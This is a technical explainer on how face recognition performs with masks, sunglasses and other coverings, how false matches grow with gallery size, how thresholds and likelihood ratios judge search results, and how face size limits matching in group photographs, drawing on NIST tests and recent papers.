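The COVID-19 pandemic led NIST to test face recognition on masked faces on a large scale. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, July 2020) reported on 89 algorithms submitted before the pandemic. NIST added digital masks to border photographs and compared them with unmasked portraits from immigration applications, using 6.2 million images of a million people. At the threshold used, each algorithm accepted one in 100,000 pairs of different people.

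Without masks, the best algorithms missed about 0.3% of true matches. With the largest mask, which hid around 70% of the face, they missed about 5%. For the median algorithm, misses rose about tenfold when the mask left the nose uncovered, 25-fold when it covered the nose in the usual way and 36-fold when it reached nearly to the eyes. Wide masks caused about twice as many misses as rounder, N95-type masks. Most algorithms also made more errors with black masks than with light-blue ones, but the team could not explain why.

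Four months later, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 newer algorithms, and developers had evidently adapted some of them to masks.

| Masked probe against unmasked portrait | Submitted before the pandemic | Submitted after mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Misses by the best algorithms, largest mask | about 5% | about 5% |
| Misses by some others that missed under 1% of unmasked faces | 20–50% | 10–40% |
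| Increase in misses for the median algorithm, typical mask | 25 times | 20 times |

Adapting to masks mainly helped algorithms that had done badly. One developer cut its misses from 43% to 5% by July 2020 (NIST, 2020). The best algorithms had less room to improve, and a few from before the pandemic were still among the most accurate. According to Ngan and colleagues, accuracy on masked faces in late 2020 matched the best results for unmasked faces in mid-2017, a setback of about three years.

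When only the probe photograph showed a masked face, most algorithms produced slightly fewer false matches than with no masks, usually by a factor of less than two. When both photographs showed masked faces, most produced 10 to 100 times as many as with no masks at the same threshold. A system set to accept one stranger in 100,000 would then accept between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Many algorithms also missed fewer true matches in this case, as with the bearded men. Both photographs could show masks at an airport that photographs passengers at check-in and again at the gate. Two algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, had nearly the same false match rate for every combination of masked and unmasked photographs.

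These tests used only plain digital masks, travellers who mostly faced the camera, and one-to-one comparison, and did not cover sunglasses. NIST continued the mask test after 2020, and *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a page by the vendor Neurotechnology, reports 263 submissions.

Wearing a mask to avoid identification gave little protection against the best algorithms in 2020. They still matched about 95% of people with most of the face hidden, at least when the photograph was otherwise good.

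### Sunglasses

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, tested sunglasses, which hide the eyes but leave the mouth visible. They used a commercial app to add dark glasses to 15,088 good frontal photographs of 575 white women and 687 white men, so each original and its edited copy differed only in the area of the glasses. In an older set of photographs, real sunglasses lowered similarity scores more than the app's did, possibly because of reflections, so the experiment may understate the effect.

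Each person's latest photograph was the probe, and the gallery held their older ones. The team used 575 of the men to keep the comparison between the sexes fair. Two matchers, one trained with ArcFace and one with AdaFace, searched the gallery without a threshold. For every probe, the team subtracted the highest wrong-person score from the highest right-person score. The difference is the right person's lead, and a negative value is a rank-one error.

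With AdaFace, sunglasses shifted this lead by about 0.19 on the cosine scale. Tian and colleagues chose levels of blur and shrinking to match that shift, which took either strong blur or shrinking the face to 37 by 37 pixels. A sharp photograph of someone in sunglasses may therefore be no easier to match than a visibly blurred photograph of someone without them.

A shift of 0.19 caused almost no errors because nearly everyone started with a larger lead. Sunglasses and blur together shifted it by 0.36 to 0.37, nearly the sum of their separate effects. Someone with a lead of 0.30 would still come first with either problem but could lose first place with both. Errors therefore rose sharply when the team combined them:

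| Added to the probe | Women, AdaFace | Men, AdaFace | Women, ArcFace | Men, ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong blur | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shrinking to 37 by 37 pixels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses and blur | 4.5% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Sunglasses and shrinking | 3.3% | 0.9% | 3.7% | 0.7% |

The highest error rates, for AdaFace with sunglasses and blur, amount to 26 of 575 women and 9 of 575 men. Real searches are likely to produce more errors, because this gallery held only 575 people of each sex, with about 11 good photographs of each person.

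### Putting sunglasses on the gallery

Sunglasses lower a score partly because they hide the eyes and partly because the gallery photograph has no sunglasses. An operator can't recover the hidden eyes but can reduce the mismatch by adding sunglasses to the gallery photograph. Tian and colleagues prefer this to removing the sunglasses from the probe, which would mean inventing the eyes.

Adding sunglasses to every gallery photograph recovered 28% to 29% of the lost lead for women and 36% to 38% for men, without retraining. Adding them to only one photograph per person recovered 10% to 16%. Full recovery is impossible because the eyes remain hidden and the app gave different photographs different styles of glasses. The team suggests using glasses like those in the probe photograph.

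These percentages describe the gap between scores. They do not mean that the method prevented 38% of wrong matches, because sunglasses alone had caused hardly any. The change also shifted the highest wrong-person scores, so a system that uses a threshold would need a new one. NIST's results for two masked photographs suggest that keeping the old threshold could be risky.

### Which parts of the face matter most

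*End2End Occluded Face Recognition by Masking Corrupted Features* (2021) compared nine kinds of covering, including ones over the eyes, nose, mouth and half of the face. Hiding the eyes reduced accuracy considerably, while hiding the mouth made little difference. Hiding the left half of the face gave similar results to hiding the right half.

*VOIDFace* (2025) tested a system that divides the face into patches. On every test set, the nose patch gave the highest accuracy when used alone, and removing it caused a significant drop. The paper attributes this to the nose changing shape less than most other features. In one version of the system, the mouth gave higher accuracy than the eyes or eyebrows on two test sets built around differences in age.

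The ranking may depend on the matcher, because the experiments exclude the eyes in different ways. Covering the eyes removes information and also adds an object to a picture that the network processes as a whole, whereas a patch system can leave the eyes out. NIST's mask results are consistent with the nose being useful, since misses more than doubled when the mask covered it, although a higher mask also hides more of the cheeks.

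A hat mostly hides the forehead, and a hand held to the face often hides the mouth or nose. *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* (2018) examined the effect of covering these areas in everyday photographs, using older networks. Accuracy fell by large margins when the forehead, or the mouth and nose, was hidden in one of the two photographs being compared. It fell about as much when the same area was hidden in both.

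Cropping removes detail from a face without adding an object such as a mask or glasses. But the software must still fill a square of fixed size, and if it pads the missing area with a plain colour, the padding could itself become a shared feature. A tight crop may also remove the landmarks that the software needs to align the face. Ngan and colleagues warn of a related problem with masks, where an algorithm can locate the face wrongly and still produce an embedding, without alerting the operator.

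### Matching from the visible part

The tightest useful crop shows only the area around the eyes. In *Leveraging Large-Scale Face Datasets for Deep Periocular Recognition via Ocular Cropping*, Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2025) trained three networks on 1.9 million such crops. They then compared everyday photographs of 368 people, scoring the left and right eyes separately and averaging the scores. At the threshold where the false match and miss rates are equal, both were 9% to 15%, compared with 3% to 6% for whole faces in earlier work on the same photographs.

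On selfies taken with on-screen guidance, however, both rates were only 1% to 2%. So the eyes can be enough to tell people apart, but the picture has to be good. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues excluded faces whose eyes were less than 50 pixels apart from their training crops, which would rule out GaitFace's ordinary-lens photographs from 100 metres.

An eye-region matcher can replace a whole-face matcher when the person in the probe is wearing a mask. Ngan and colleagues outlined such a design in 2020, and *MGFace* (Che, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar one that uses the whole upper face. The system first predicts whether the person is wearing a mask. If so, it finds the 100 most similar gallery faces in the usual way, then ranks them again by comparing only patches from the upper face. With FaceNet, an older network, the right person came first in 96% of searches without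 masks and 59% with digital masks. The second ranking raised the masked result to 70%, but it cannot help if the right person is not among the first 100.

Ignoring the covered area does not always help. In *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification*, Pararajasingham (2026) adapted a general-purpose image network to whole faces, to the eye region and to both together. On photographs of people in real masks, the network scored a random same-person pair higher than a random pair of strangers 92% of the time using the eye region and 89% using the whole face. For sunglasses, an equal mix of the two did best.

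The order changed when the threshold was strict enough to hold the false match rate to 1%. The eye region alone then found only 9% of true matches among the masked photographs, compared with 26% for the whole face and 29% for an equal mix of the two. These figures are weak evidence about what a good matcher could do, because they come from 47 same-person pairs from nine people and the network had fewer than 4,500 training photographs. They do show that a method can be better at separating most pairs and still perform worse at the threshold an operator would choose.

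Another approach is to reconstruct the hidden area. *MoDE* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates several versions of the complete face, then weights the results by how much each version contributes to identifying the person. This makes the system less dependent on one guess, but reconstruction can still add false detail, as can software that restores a blurred face.

### Training on covered faces

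A network can learn to produce similar embeddings for a person with and without a covering, but only if its training set contains enough covered faces. Tian and colleagues ran a sunglasses detector on WebFace4M, a widely used collection of four million pictures, and it flagged fewer than 4% of them. They then trained networks on half a million pictures, replacing ordinary photographs with ones of people in sunglasses until these made up 23% of the set.

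Raising the share of training photos that showed sunglasses from 0% to 23% cut rank-one errors by 43% for women in sunglasses and eliminated them for men. Training on computer-generated pictures of the same people in sunglasses cut errors for women by 57%. Accuracy on general test sets stayed at about 95%, so the network did not become noticeably worse at recognising other faces.

Adding masks to training pictures also improves accuracy on masked faces. *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that included engineers at the Chinese aviation technology company TravelSky, tested networks at a false match rate of one in 10,000. A 100-layer network was 99.1% accurate on unmasked pairs but 80.9% accurate on masked ones. A version trained with masks on 15% of the pictures reached 90.1% on masked pairs, which removed about half of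 the errors that masks had caused, and lost almost no accuracy on unmasked pairs.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent networks still make several times as many errors on covered faces as on uncovered ones. *LVFace* (2025), the paper behind the large network in the GaitFace test, reports 93.6% on the masked part of a public benchmark, compared with a main score of 98.5%. The best rival reached 94.0% on the masked part. The table gives these and other recent results as error rates.

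| Study | Test | Errors, uncovered | Errors, covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVFace | masked part of a benchmark, compared with its main score | 1.5% | 6.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | masked pairs, FMR of one in 10,000 | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | masked search among 10,000, wrong person first | 1.6% | 8.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | masked search among 100,000, wrong person first | 3.0% | 16.3% |
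| Che and colleagues | masked search among 1,659 people, wrong person first | 4.4% | 29.8% |
| Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues | eye region only, equal error rates | 3–6% | 9–15% |

Zhang and colleagues used a 100-layer network for comparisons and a small transformer, which did better on masked faces, for searches. Their test pictures came from the same web collection as the training pictures, which may have made the task easier. Even so, the networks missed more masked faces than the best algorithms in NIST's 2020 tests, which used a stricter threshold. NIST used photographs of cooperative travellers, so this does not mean the technology has got worse, but the low error rates at a border may not apply to masked faces in everyday photographs.

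Results also vary widely between products. In *Mask-up*, Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2024) tested four commercial and nine open-source systems on faces with digitally added masks. Three of the commercial systems and five of the open-source ones were highly inaccurate, and the lowest accuracy was 0%. For three of the commercial products, they used a confidence threshold of 80%, following police practice, although Amazon recommends 99% for its product. At 99%, the products would have missed even more true matches.

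### Thresholds for covered faces

One way to account for shared features is to adjust the threshold for each pair of photographs. Ozturk and colleagues set separate thresholds according to how similar the two men's facial hair was, then tested them on different people. Among white men, the new thresholds reduced the ratio of the highest false match rate to the lowest from 26 to 1.3. Among Black men, the ratio fell from 10.7 to 1.8.

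Adjusting the threshold for covered faces depends on measuring the covering well. *PLGSA-Transformer* (2026) tried to adjust it to how much of a face a mask hid, but its network gave nearly every masked face the same estimate. The threshold rose only from 0.355 to between 0.367 and 0.370, and the estimates did not separate right matches from wrong ones. The training labels recorded only whether a mask was present, not how much of the face it covered.

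Small test sets are another obstacle. Pararajasingham chose thresholds on one group of people and found that those thresholds gave different false match rates on another group. For masks, the first group supplied only 270 pairs of strangers. A matcher that wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in 100 would still have about a 7% chance of making no false matches in 270 independent pairs.

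## Searching large galleries and judging the top result

A threshold strict enough for comparing two photographs can be far too lax for searching a gallery, because each comparison with a stranger is another chance of a false match. If the gallery has no photograph of the person in the probe, any name the search returns is wrong, no matter how sharp the probe is.

### How false matches add up

Take an out-of-gallery probe, a photograph of someone who is not in the gallery. The chance that one comparison stays below the threshold is 1 − FMR. If the gallery holds one photograph each of N people and the comparisons are independent, the chance that all N stay below is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. FPIR is the chance that at least one of them does not:

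FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−N × FMR)

The approximation works because 1 − x is almost equal to e^(−x) when x is tiny. If N × FMR is well below 1, FPIR is roughly N × FMR, so a gallery ten times as large produces roughly ten times as many searches with a false match.

| People in the gallery | FPIR at an FMR of one in a million | FMR needed for an FPIR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 2 in a million |
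| 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1.6 million | 80% | 6 in 10 billion |
| 12 million | over 99.99% | 8 in 100 billion |

At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, a search of 1.6 million photographs returns at least one false match for about four in five probes of people who are not in the gallery. With N photographs in the gallery, the expected number of false matches is N × FMR, or 1.6, and the probability of getting none is e^(−1.6), or about 0.20. Grother notes that Apple quotes about the same rate for unlocking a phone by face, but the phone compares each face only with its owner's.

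Small galleries also produce false matches if enough people walk past the camera. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against a book of 500 known cheats. At an FMR of one in a million, one visitor in 2,000 sets off a false match, which makes five a day if 10,000 people visit. If the system also caught one real cheat that day, five of the six alerts would still be wrong.

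### Relatives and look-alikes

The comparisons in a search are not independent, because they all involve the same probe. Some people resemble many others in the gallery and some resemble hardly anyone. The average number of false matches per search is still N × FMR, but the false matches are concentrated in some searches. Suppose searches of 1.6 million photographs produce 1.6 false matches on average, and all of them come from a tenth of the probes. Those probes average 16 false matches each and the others get none, so FPIR is at most 10%, where the formula gives 80%. Fewer people are affected than the formula predicts, but those people are wrongly matched many times. Likewise, someone in the gallery whose photograph resembles many others can come up repeatedly in searches for other people.

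Relatives cause the opposite error. A test on a few million random pairs of strangers will probably not include a pair of twins, but a national gallery may well contain the twin of the person in the probe. The FMR measured on such a test is then too low for that gallery.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) describes an experiment with twins. The testers enrolled 640,000 mugshots, added photographs of one twin from each pair, and searched with photographs of both. The twin who was not enrolled usually scored a little lower than the enrolled one, but very often still scored above a threshold set to produce a false match in only one search in 1,000. The system correctly rejected some fraternal twins, mostly those of different sexes.

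A rough calculation suggests that same-sex twins alone could account for much of an FPIR of 0.1% in a gallery of 12 million, if the system matched them all. By Grother's figures, 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins and 2.4% are fraternal twins, of whom 58% have a twin of the same sex. About 2.1% of people therefore have a same-sex twin. Such a gallery holds about 3.5% of the country's population of roughly 340 million. If twins are as likely as anyone else to be in it, about 0.07% of the people who are absent from the gallery have a same-sex twin who is present. The share is lower for adults, because twin births have become more common since 1980.

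In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) ran 331,201 searches for people who were absent from a gallery of 12 million, or almost four trillion comparisons. The two most accurate algorithms missed few people until the threshold was strict enough to allow a false match in only one search in 400, or about one comparison in five billion. Misses rose rapidly at stricter thresholds. Look-alikes and twins produced the highest similarity scores between different people, and these overlapped with the scores of true matches between poor or old photographs. Some apparent false matches were correct, because a few people were in the gallery under two identities.

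Multiplying a one-to-one error rate by N also gives the wrong FPIR for some algorithms. These adjust their scores to the size of the gallery, so FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows, without a higher threshold. An operator has to measure their FPIR by running searches.

### Accuracy by type of photograph

Miss rates depend heavily on the kind of photograph. The table gives the share of enrolled people whom searches failed to return at or above the threshold. The figures for mugshots, webcams and "wild" pictures (press and amateur photographs) are ranges across eight leading algorithms in NIST's 2019 report. The figure for border photographs comes from ID Tech's account of a NIST test.

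| Photograph searched | FPIR | Missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot | 1% | 0.4–2.8% | NIST |
| Webcam picture taken in detention | 1% | 1.3–10.2% | NIST |
| Wild photograph | 1% | 30.6–38.1% | NIST |
| Mugshot, against 12 million people | 0.1% | 3–5% (best two algorithms) | Grother and colleagues |
| Traveller kiosk | not given | often over 20% | Grother and colleagues |
| Border, against 1.6 million photographs | 0.3% | 0.35% (IDEMIA) | ID Tech |

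The kiosk photographs are the closest of these to faces cut from a group picture. They were not taken for face recognition, and Grother and colleagues found that even the more accurate algorithms performed poorly on faces cropped by the edge of the image and on heads tilted far down. They also report that a few algorithms matched profile photographs to frontal ones almost as accurately as the best algorithms of about 2010 matched frontal photographs to each other.

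Most of these figures are old, and the best algorithms have improved since. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) lists miss rates of 0.10% to 0.15% at an FPIR of 0.1% for four vendors, but doesn't give the gallery size or the type of photograph.

In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's latest round of face recognition tests. ID Tech's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) adds that the company came first in every mugshot search, including one against 12 million identities, and cut its errors on visa photographs by more than 40% compared with its 2025 submission. Neither source gives the error rates.

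With poor pictures such as the wild photographs, applying a threshold causes many more misses. Without one, the eight algorithms in NIST's 2019 test failed to rank the right person first in 3.3% to 8.8% of searches. With the threshold set for a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1%, they missed the right person in about a third of searches.

Gallery size affects ranking much less than it affects false matches. With NEC's algorithm, the share of searches that failed to rank the right person first rose from 0.26% in a gallery of 640,000 people to 0.31% in one of 12 million. NIST describes this growth as a power law, a × N^b, where N is the gallery size and b is around 0.06 for some of the more accurate algorithms. With that exponent, an almost 19-fold larger gallery raises the miss rate by a factor of about 1.2, which matches the measured increase. At a fixed threshold and a low false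 match rate (FMR), the same growth would multiply the false positive identification rate (FPIR) by almost 19.

This is why police can search enormous databases. A stranger added to the gallery displaces the right person only by scoring higher, which rarely happens when the photographs of that person are good. The time between photographs reduces accuracy more than the size of the gallery does. At an FPIR of 0.1%, Microsoft's algorithm missed 2.7% of people whose two photographs were up to two years apart and 25.9% of those whose photographs were 14 to 18 years apart. For NEC's algorithm, misses rose from 0.7% to 2.7%.

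### Why a search without a threshold always names someone

NIST divides searches by what the operator expects to find. When a gym checks people at its entrance, most of them are in the gallery, and the system should return one name. When people are checked against a watchlist of deportees, most are not on it, and the system should usually return no names. An investigator with a crime-scene photograph often has no expectation either way, and typically sets the threshold to zero and asks for a fixed number of candidates.

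A search with no threshold always returns a top candidate, so every probe image of someone who is not in the gallery produces a false positive, and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100%. This is true even of the most accurate algorithm, because the search cannot return "no match".

A larger gallery also makes the wrong candidate look more convincing. For the network that Dai and colleagues studied, one pair of strangers in 10,000 scored about 0.20 or more, and one in a million scored at least 0.34. By the formula above, the best-scoring stranger reaches 0.20 in 63% of searches of a gallery of 10,000, and 0.34 in the same share of searches of a gallery of a million. In the larger gallery, the software has in effect picked the closest look-alike out of a million people, so it is risky to show that person to a witness as the only suspect.

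### The chance that the top name is right

How far to trust a returned name depends on the system's error rates and on how likely the person was to be in the gallery. Suppose investigators run 1,000 searches and the person in the probe is in the gallery for 200 of them, or 20%. At an FPIR of 1%, NIST found that an algorithm from the Chinese company Yitu missed 0.7% of people in mugshots, which stand in here for sharp probes, and 30.6% in wild photographs, which stand in for poor ones.

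| Out of 1,000 searches | Sharp probe | Poor probe |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled people correctly returned (of 200) | 199 | 139 |
| Absent people wrongly matched (of 800) | 8 | 8 |
| Chance that a returned name is right | 96% | 95% |
| Chance that the person is enrolled after an empty result | 0.2% | 7% |
| Chance that the top name is right with no threshold | 20% | 19% |

The figures in the third row are 199 ÷ (199 + 8) and 139 ÷ (139 + 8). They don't account for the rare searches in which an enrolled person and a stranger both score above the threshold.

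A returned name is about as reliable with a poor probe as with a sharp one. Poor probes mainly produce more empty results and make those results less informative. Reliability holds up only because NIST set a separate threshold for wild photographs to keep their FPIR at 1%. An operator who reuses a threshold set on sharp pictures can't count on that rate, especially if the gallery photographs are poor too. If FPIR for the poor probes were 10%, the searches would return 80 wrong names along with the 139 right ones, and a returned name would be right only 63% of the time.

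Without a threshold, probe quality hardly matters either. The algorithm ranks the right person first in nearly every search where that person is enrolled, but it also returns a top-ranked face in the other 800 searches, where the person is not enrolled. A top rank alone is therefore correct about 20% of the time, which is roughly the share of searches where the person is enrolled.

That starting chance is the hardest number to estimate. If it were 2% instead of 20%, a name returned above the threshold would be right 67% of the time for the sharp probe and 59% for the poor one. With no threshold, the top name would be right about 2% of the time. A national mugshot gallery covers only a few per cent of the population, though someone who commits a crime is more likely than average to have been arrested before. For a passer-by in a photograph of a crowd, 2% could easily be a better guess than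 20%.

### Fixed thresholds

The simplest way to judge the top result is with a fixed threshold. It can keep false positives to a chosen rate if someone has measured the rate on similar probes and a gallery of similar size. But it throws away information, since a score just above the threshold counts the same as one far above it.

A threshold protects people from false matches only if the operator does not lower it to get a result. Grother illustrates this with a search in the style of Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police. The search returns nothing at a threshold of 45, but the investigator can then lower the threshold to 42, and two candidates appear, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. The empty first result was evidence that the person might not be in the gallery. An investigator who keeps lowering the threshold until a candidate appears will always get one, even when the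 person is not in the gallery.

The other weakness is photograph quality. Grother shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels that scored highly against a larger picture of a different person. He also shows that both false matches and misses become more common as heads turn to the side. Using one threshold for all probes therefore gives different error rates for different kinds of picture, and the operator sees only that the score passed the threshold.

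### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio (LR) keeps the information that a threshold discards. It is the probability of a given score if the two photographs show the same person, divided by the probability of that score if they show different people. In the earlier worked example, a score of 0.93 was equally common among mated and non-mated comparisons, so its LR was 1 and it was no evidence either way.

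The ratio combines with the starting chance through Bayes' rule:

odds after the comparison = odds before × LR

In the 1,000 searches above, the odds that the person was enrolled were 200 to 800, or one to four. Searches with a sharp probe returned a name for 99.3% of enrolled people and 1% of the others, a ratio of 99. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of about 25 to one, the 96% in the table. For the poor probe, the ratio was 69. Without a threshold, the ratio is 1, because somebody comes first in every search, whether or not the person is enrolled.

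Those ratios apply to any name above the threshold. A ratio for the exact score needs calibration, which uses comparisons with known answers to estimate how often each score occurs among mated and non-mated pairs. A common method is to fit the line log LR = a + b × score to those comparisons. The calibration can then be tested on a fresh set with equal numbers of mated and non-mated comparisons, where about 100 of every 101 pairs given a ratio of 100 should show the same person.

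Calibration has to match the quality of the probe, because the same score can be stronger evidence of a match when the probe is blurred. Suppose that, with sharp probes, one mated comparison in 100 scores between 0.40 and 0.45, and one non-mated comparison in 10 million does. A score in that range is then 100,000 times as likely from a mated comparison as from a non-mated one. Blur lowers the scores of true matches but hardly changes those of strangers when the gallery is sharp, as the MORPH blur experiment found. If blur brings ten mated comparisons in 100 into that range, the ratio rises to a million. The score is weaker evidence for a sharp probe because a sharp photograph of the right person would normally have scored higher. If both photographs are poor, strangers' scores can rise as well, which lowers the ratio. A calibration that is right on average may also be wrong for particular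 groups of people.

The larger the gallery, the higher the likelihood ratio needed to be confident in the top candidate. If a gallery has 12 million entries and a 20% chance of including the person, each entry has a one in 60 million chance of being the right one before the search, and there is an 80% chance that none of them is. If the top candidate then has a ratio of a million and all the others score low enough to rule out, the odds that the candidate is the right person are (1,000,000 ÷ 60,000,000) to 0.8, a probability of only 2%. Reaching 95% would take a ratio of about 900 million.

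To measure ratios of that size directly, a laboratory needs billions of non-mated comparisons. Mugshots make this easy, since one search of a national gallery produces millions. Probes that resemble the one in the case are scarcer. A police force would need many surveillance stills of people it had already identified, and comparing a few hundred stills with millions of mugshots would still test only a few hundred probe faces.

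An alternative is to calibrate whole searches. The operator records the top score from each of many searches, some for people who are enrolled and some for people who are not, and compares how often each score occurs in the two groups. The ratio of those frequencies already accounts for the chance that one of the many strangers in the gallery scores highly, so the operator can multiply it directly by the prior odds that the person is enrolled. Thousands of searches could be enough, but the result is valid only for that gallery at roughly that size.

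### The ranks of a person's other photographs

Many galleries hold several photographs of the same person. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) use the other photographs of the top-ranked person to judge whether the match is correct. If it is, those photographs should also rank near the top. They reason that the wrong person often comes first because of something incidental, such as an expression, a beard or the lighting. That person's other photographs may not share it, so they should rank much lower.

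When a gallery holds several photographs of each person, the ranks of a person's other photographs help show whether the top result is correct. Suppose one of Smith's four photographs ranks first. If the other three rank 2, 3 and 5, the person in the probe is probably Smith, but if they rank 40, 310 and 2,200, the first-place match looks like a coincidence. In an early check on mugshots of white women, with two photographs of each person in the gallery, the person searched for was enrolled in about 85% of the searches where the top two results were the same person.

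To train and test the method, Bhatta and colleagues took people with at least five photographs in MORPH, the mugshot collection. They used each person's latest photograph as the probe and put four others in the gallery. They ran each search twice, once with the person's photographs in the gallery and once without them. Each time, they took the person in the top-ranked photograph and recorded the ranks of that person's other three photographs. A small neural network learned to use those three ranks to predict whether the person in the probe was in the gallery. They held back a fifth of the data for testing. The person was in the gallery in half the searches, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

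The main comparison used the AdaFace matcher on photographs of Black men and included CAFace, which merges a person's photographs into one embedding and gives more weight to the better ones. The "median" method classifies each search as the kind whose typical ranks are closer to its own.

| Share of searches judged correctly | Sharp | Blurred | Downsampled to 28 × 28 | Simulated air turbulence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
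| Threshold on the highest score | 71.4% | 72.5% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| Median ranks | 83.2% | 83.3% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| CAFace | 87.1% | 92.8% | 93.5% | 92.0% |
| Rank classifier | 97.7% | 97.4% | 93.3% | 97.5% |

The rank classifier did best on everything except the downsampled probes, where CAFace was slightly ahead. The rank classifier's lead over the threshold is probably exaggerated. Bhatta and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance, at a score meant to give one false positive in 10,000, and did not look for the score that best separated the two kinds of search. Its 71% accuracy is therefore little guide to how well a carefully chosen threshold could do. They also report only overall accuracy for the threshold, which does not show whether its errors were mostly misses or mostly false positives.

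The method needs a good matcher. With FaceNet, an older network, the classifier was right in about 88% to 94% of searches with sharp probes but only 50% to 54% with downsampled ones, which is at or barely above chance. With ArcFace, accuracy on downsampled probes was 68% to 74%. With AdaFace and TransFace, a newer network, it was 86% to 96% across the four groups of people. On a second collection of photographs, accuracy with those two matchers was 93% to 96% for people in sunglasses.

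The chance that the classifier's answer is right depends on how often the person searched for is in the gallery. Bhatta and colleagues describe the method as unaffected by this, but that is true only of how the classifier reaches its answer. Assuming it makes both kinds of error equally often, if 20% of the people searched for are enrolled, an "in the gallery" verdict is right about 92% of the time for sharp probes and 78% for downsampled ones. If only 2% are enrolled, those figures fall to 47% and 22%. The classifier also gives a probability with each verdict. Because it was trained on equal numbers of searches for enrolled and unenrolled people, an operator could convert that probability into a likelihood ratio and multiply it by more realistic odds that the person is enrolled, but only after checking the probability's calibration.

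The most obvious practical limit is that the method needs more than one gallery photograph of a person, and its accuracy kept improving until there were four. NIST's 2019 mugshot gallery held 26.1 million photographs of 12 million people, an average of just over two each, and a gallery of passport or driving-licence portraits may hold only one per person. Bhatta and colleagues suggest training a separate classifier for each number of photographs.

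Their galleries were also small, with about 4,500 people in the largest group and 500 in the smallest, compared with 12 million in NIST's tests. In a gallery thousands of times larger, many more strangers can rank between two photographs of the right person, so an operator would have to retrain the classifier on that gallery.

Bhatta and colleagues trained a separate model for every combination of matcher, group of people and type of damage, 16 for each matcher on MORPH alone. Anyone using the system on a real still would first have to choose a model, even though the photograph may be blurred, small and badly lit at once. Each search also covered only people of the same sex and race as the person in the probe. They chose this because documented false arrests have involved people from the same group, but a working gallery is mixed.

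The method is also likely to be weakest when the gallery contains someone who closely resembles the person in the probe. If an identical twin is enrolled but the person is not, the twin's pictures would probably all rank near the top, and the classifier would wrongly report that the person is enrolled. Very close look-alikes could have the same effect, and a gallery of millions contains more of them than any gallery that Bhatta and colleagues tested.

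## Group photographs and crowds

A face matcher must run 30 searches to identify everyone in a photograph of 30 wedding guests, and each face has far fewer pixels than a portrait from the same camera. Any search can return a false match, so a setting that is safe for one face can often misidentify someone in the group. Face recognition cameras on city streets run the same searches on millions of passers-by. Police forces in Britain and Australia have published how often these cameras raise false alarms, but their figures do not show how many wanted people the cameras missed.

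### How many pixels each face gets

A common measure of face size is the distance between the pupils, which in adults is about 6.3 centimetres. People standing shoulder to shoulder take up roughly 50 centimetres each. If a row of n people fills a photograph W pixels wide, each person gets W/n pixels, and the gap between the eyes gets about an eighth of that:

pixels between the eyes ≈ W / (8 × n)

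| People in the row | Original photograph, 4,000 pixels wide | Shared copy, 1,080 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 |
| 10 | 50 | 14 |
| 30 | 17 | 5 |

ArcFace's standard crop places the eyes about 35 pixels apart, so software has to enlarge any face whose eyes are closer together. Ten people in the original photograph have eyes at least that far apart, but nobody in the shared copy does. A face is about 2.4 times as wide as the gap between the pupils, so the ten faces in the copy are about 32 pixels wide, close to the 28-pixel probes that caused so many rank-one errors in the MORPH experiment. With 30 people in the row, the eyes are nearly as close together as those of the volunteers the GaitFace team filmed from 100 metres with an ordinary lens.

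Photographers usually arrange large groups in several rows, so thirty people in three rows get about as many pixels per face as ten people in one row, though those at the back get fewer. If the front row is 5 metres from the camera and the back row 6.5 metres, the back row's faces are 77% as wide, with 38 pixels between the eyes instead of 50. A lens focused on the front row may also blur the back one, and a wide-angle lens stretches faces near the edges of the frame. In an unposed picture, people turn towards each other rather than the camera. One photograph can therefore contain both excellent and useless probes, so any minimum quality standard has to apply to each face separately.

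### Finding and separating the faces

Some detectors shrink every photograph to a fixed size, such as 640 pixels wide, before looking for faces. In the 4,000-pixel picture of ten people, this reduces each face from about 120 pixels to 19. With 30 people in the row, the faces shrink from 40 pixels to 6, and the detector may miss people the matcher could have recognised from the original. Cutting the photograph into overlapping tiles and searching each at full size avoids this, but it takes longer and gives the detector more background to mistake for faces.

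Faces that overlap cause a different problem. A detector usually proposes several boxes for each face. The software keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes any other that overlaps it too much, on the assumption that both mark the same face. It measures overlap as the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. For two equal boxes side by side, each w pixels wide and with centres d pixels apart, the overlap is

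(w − d) / (w + d)

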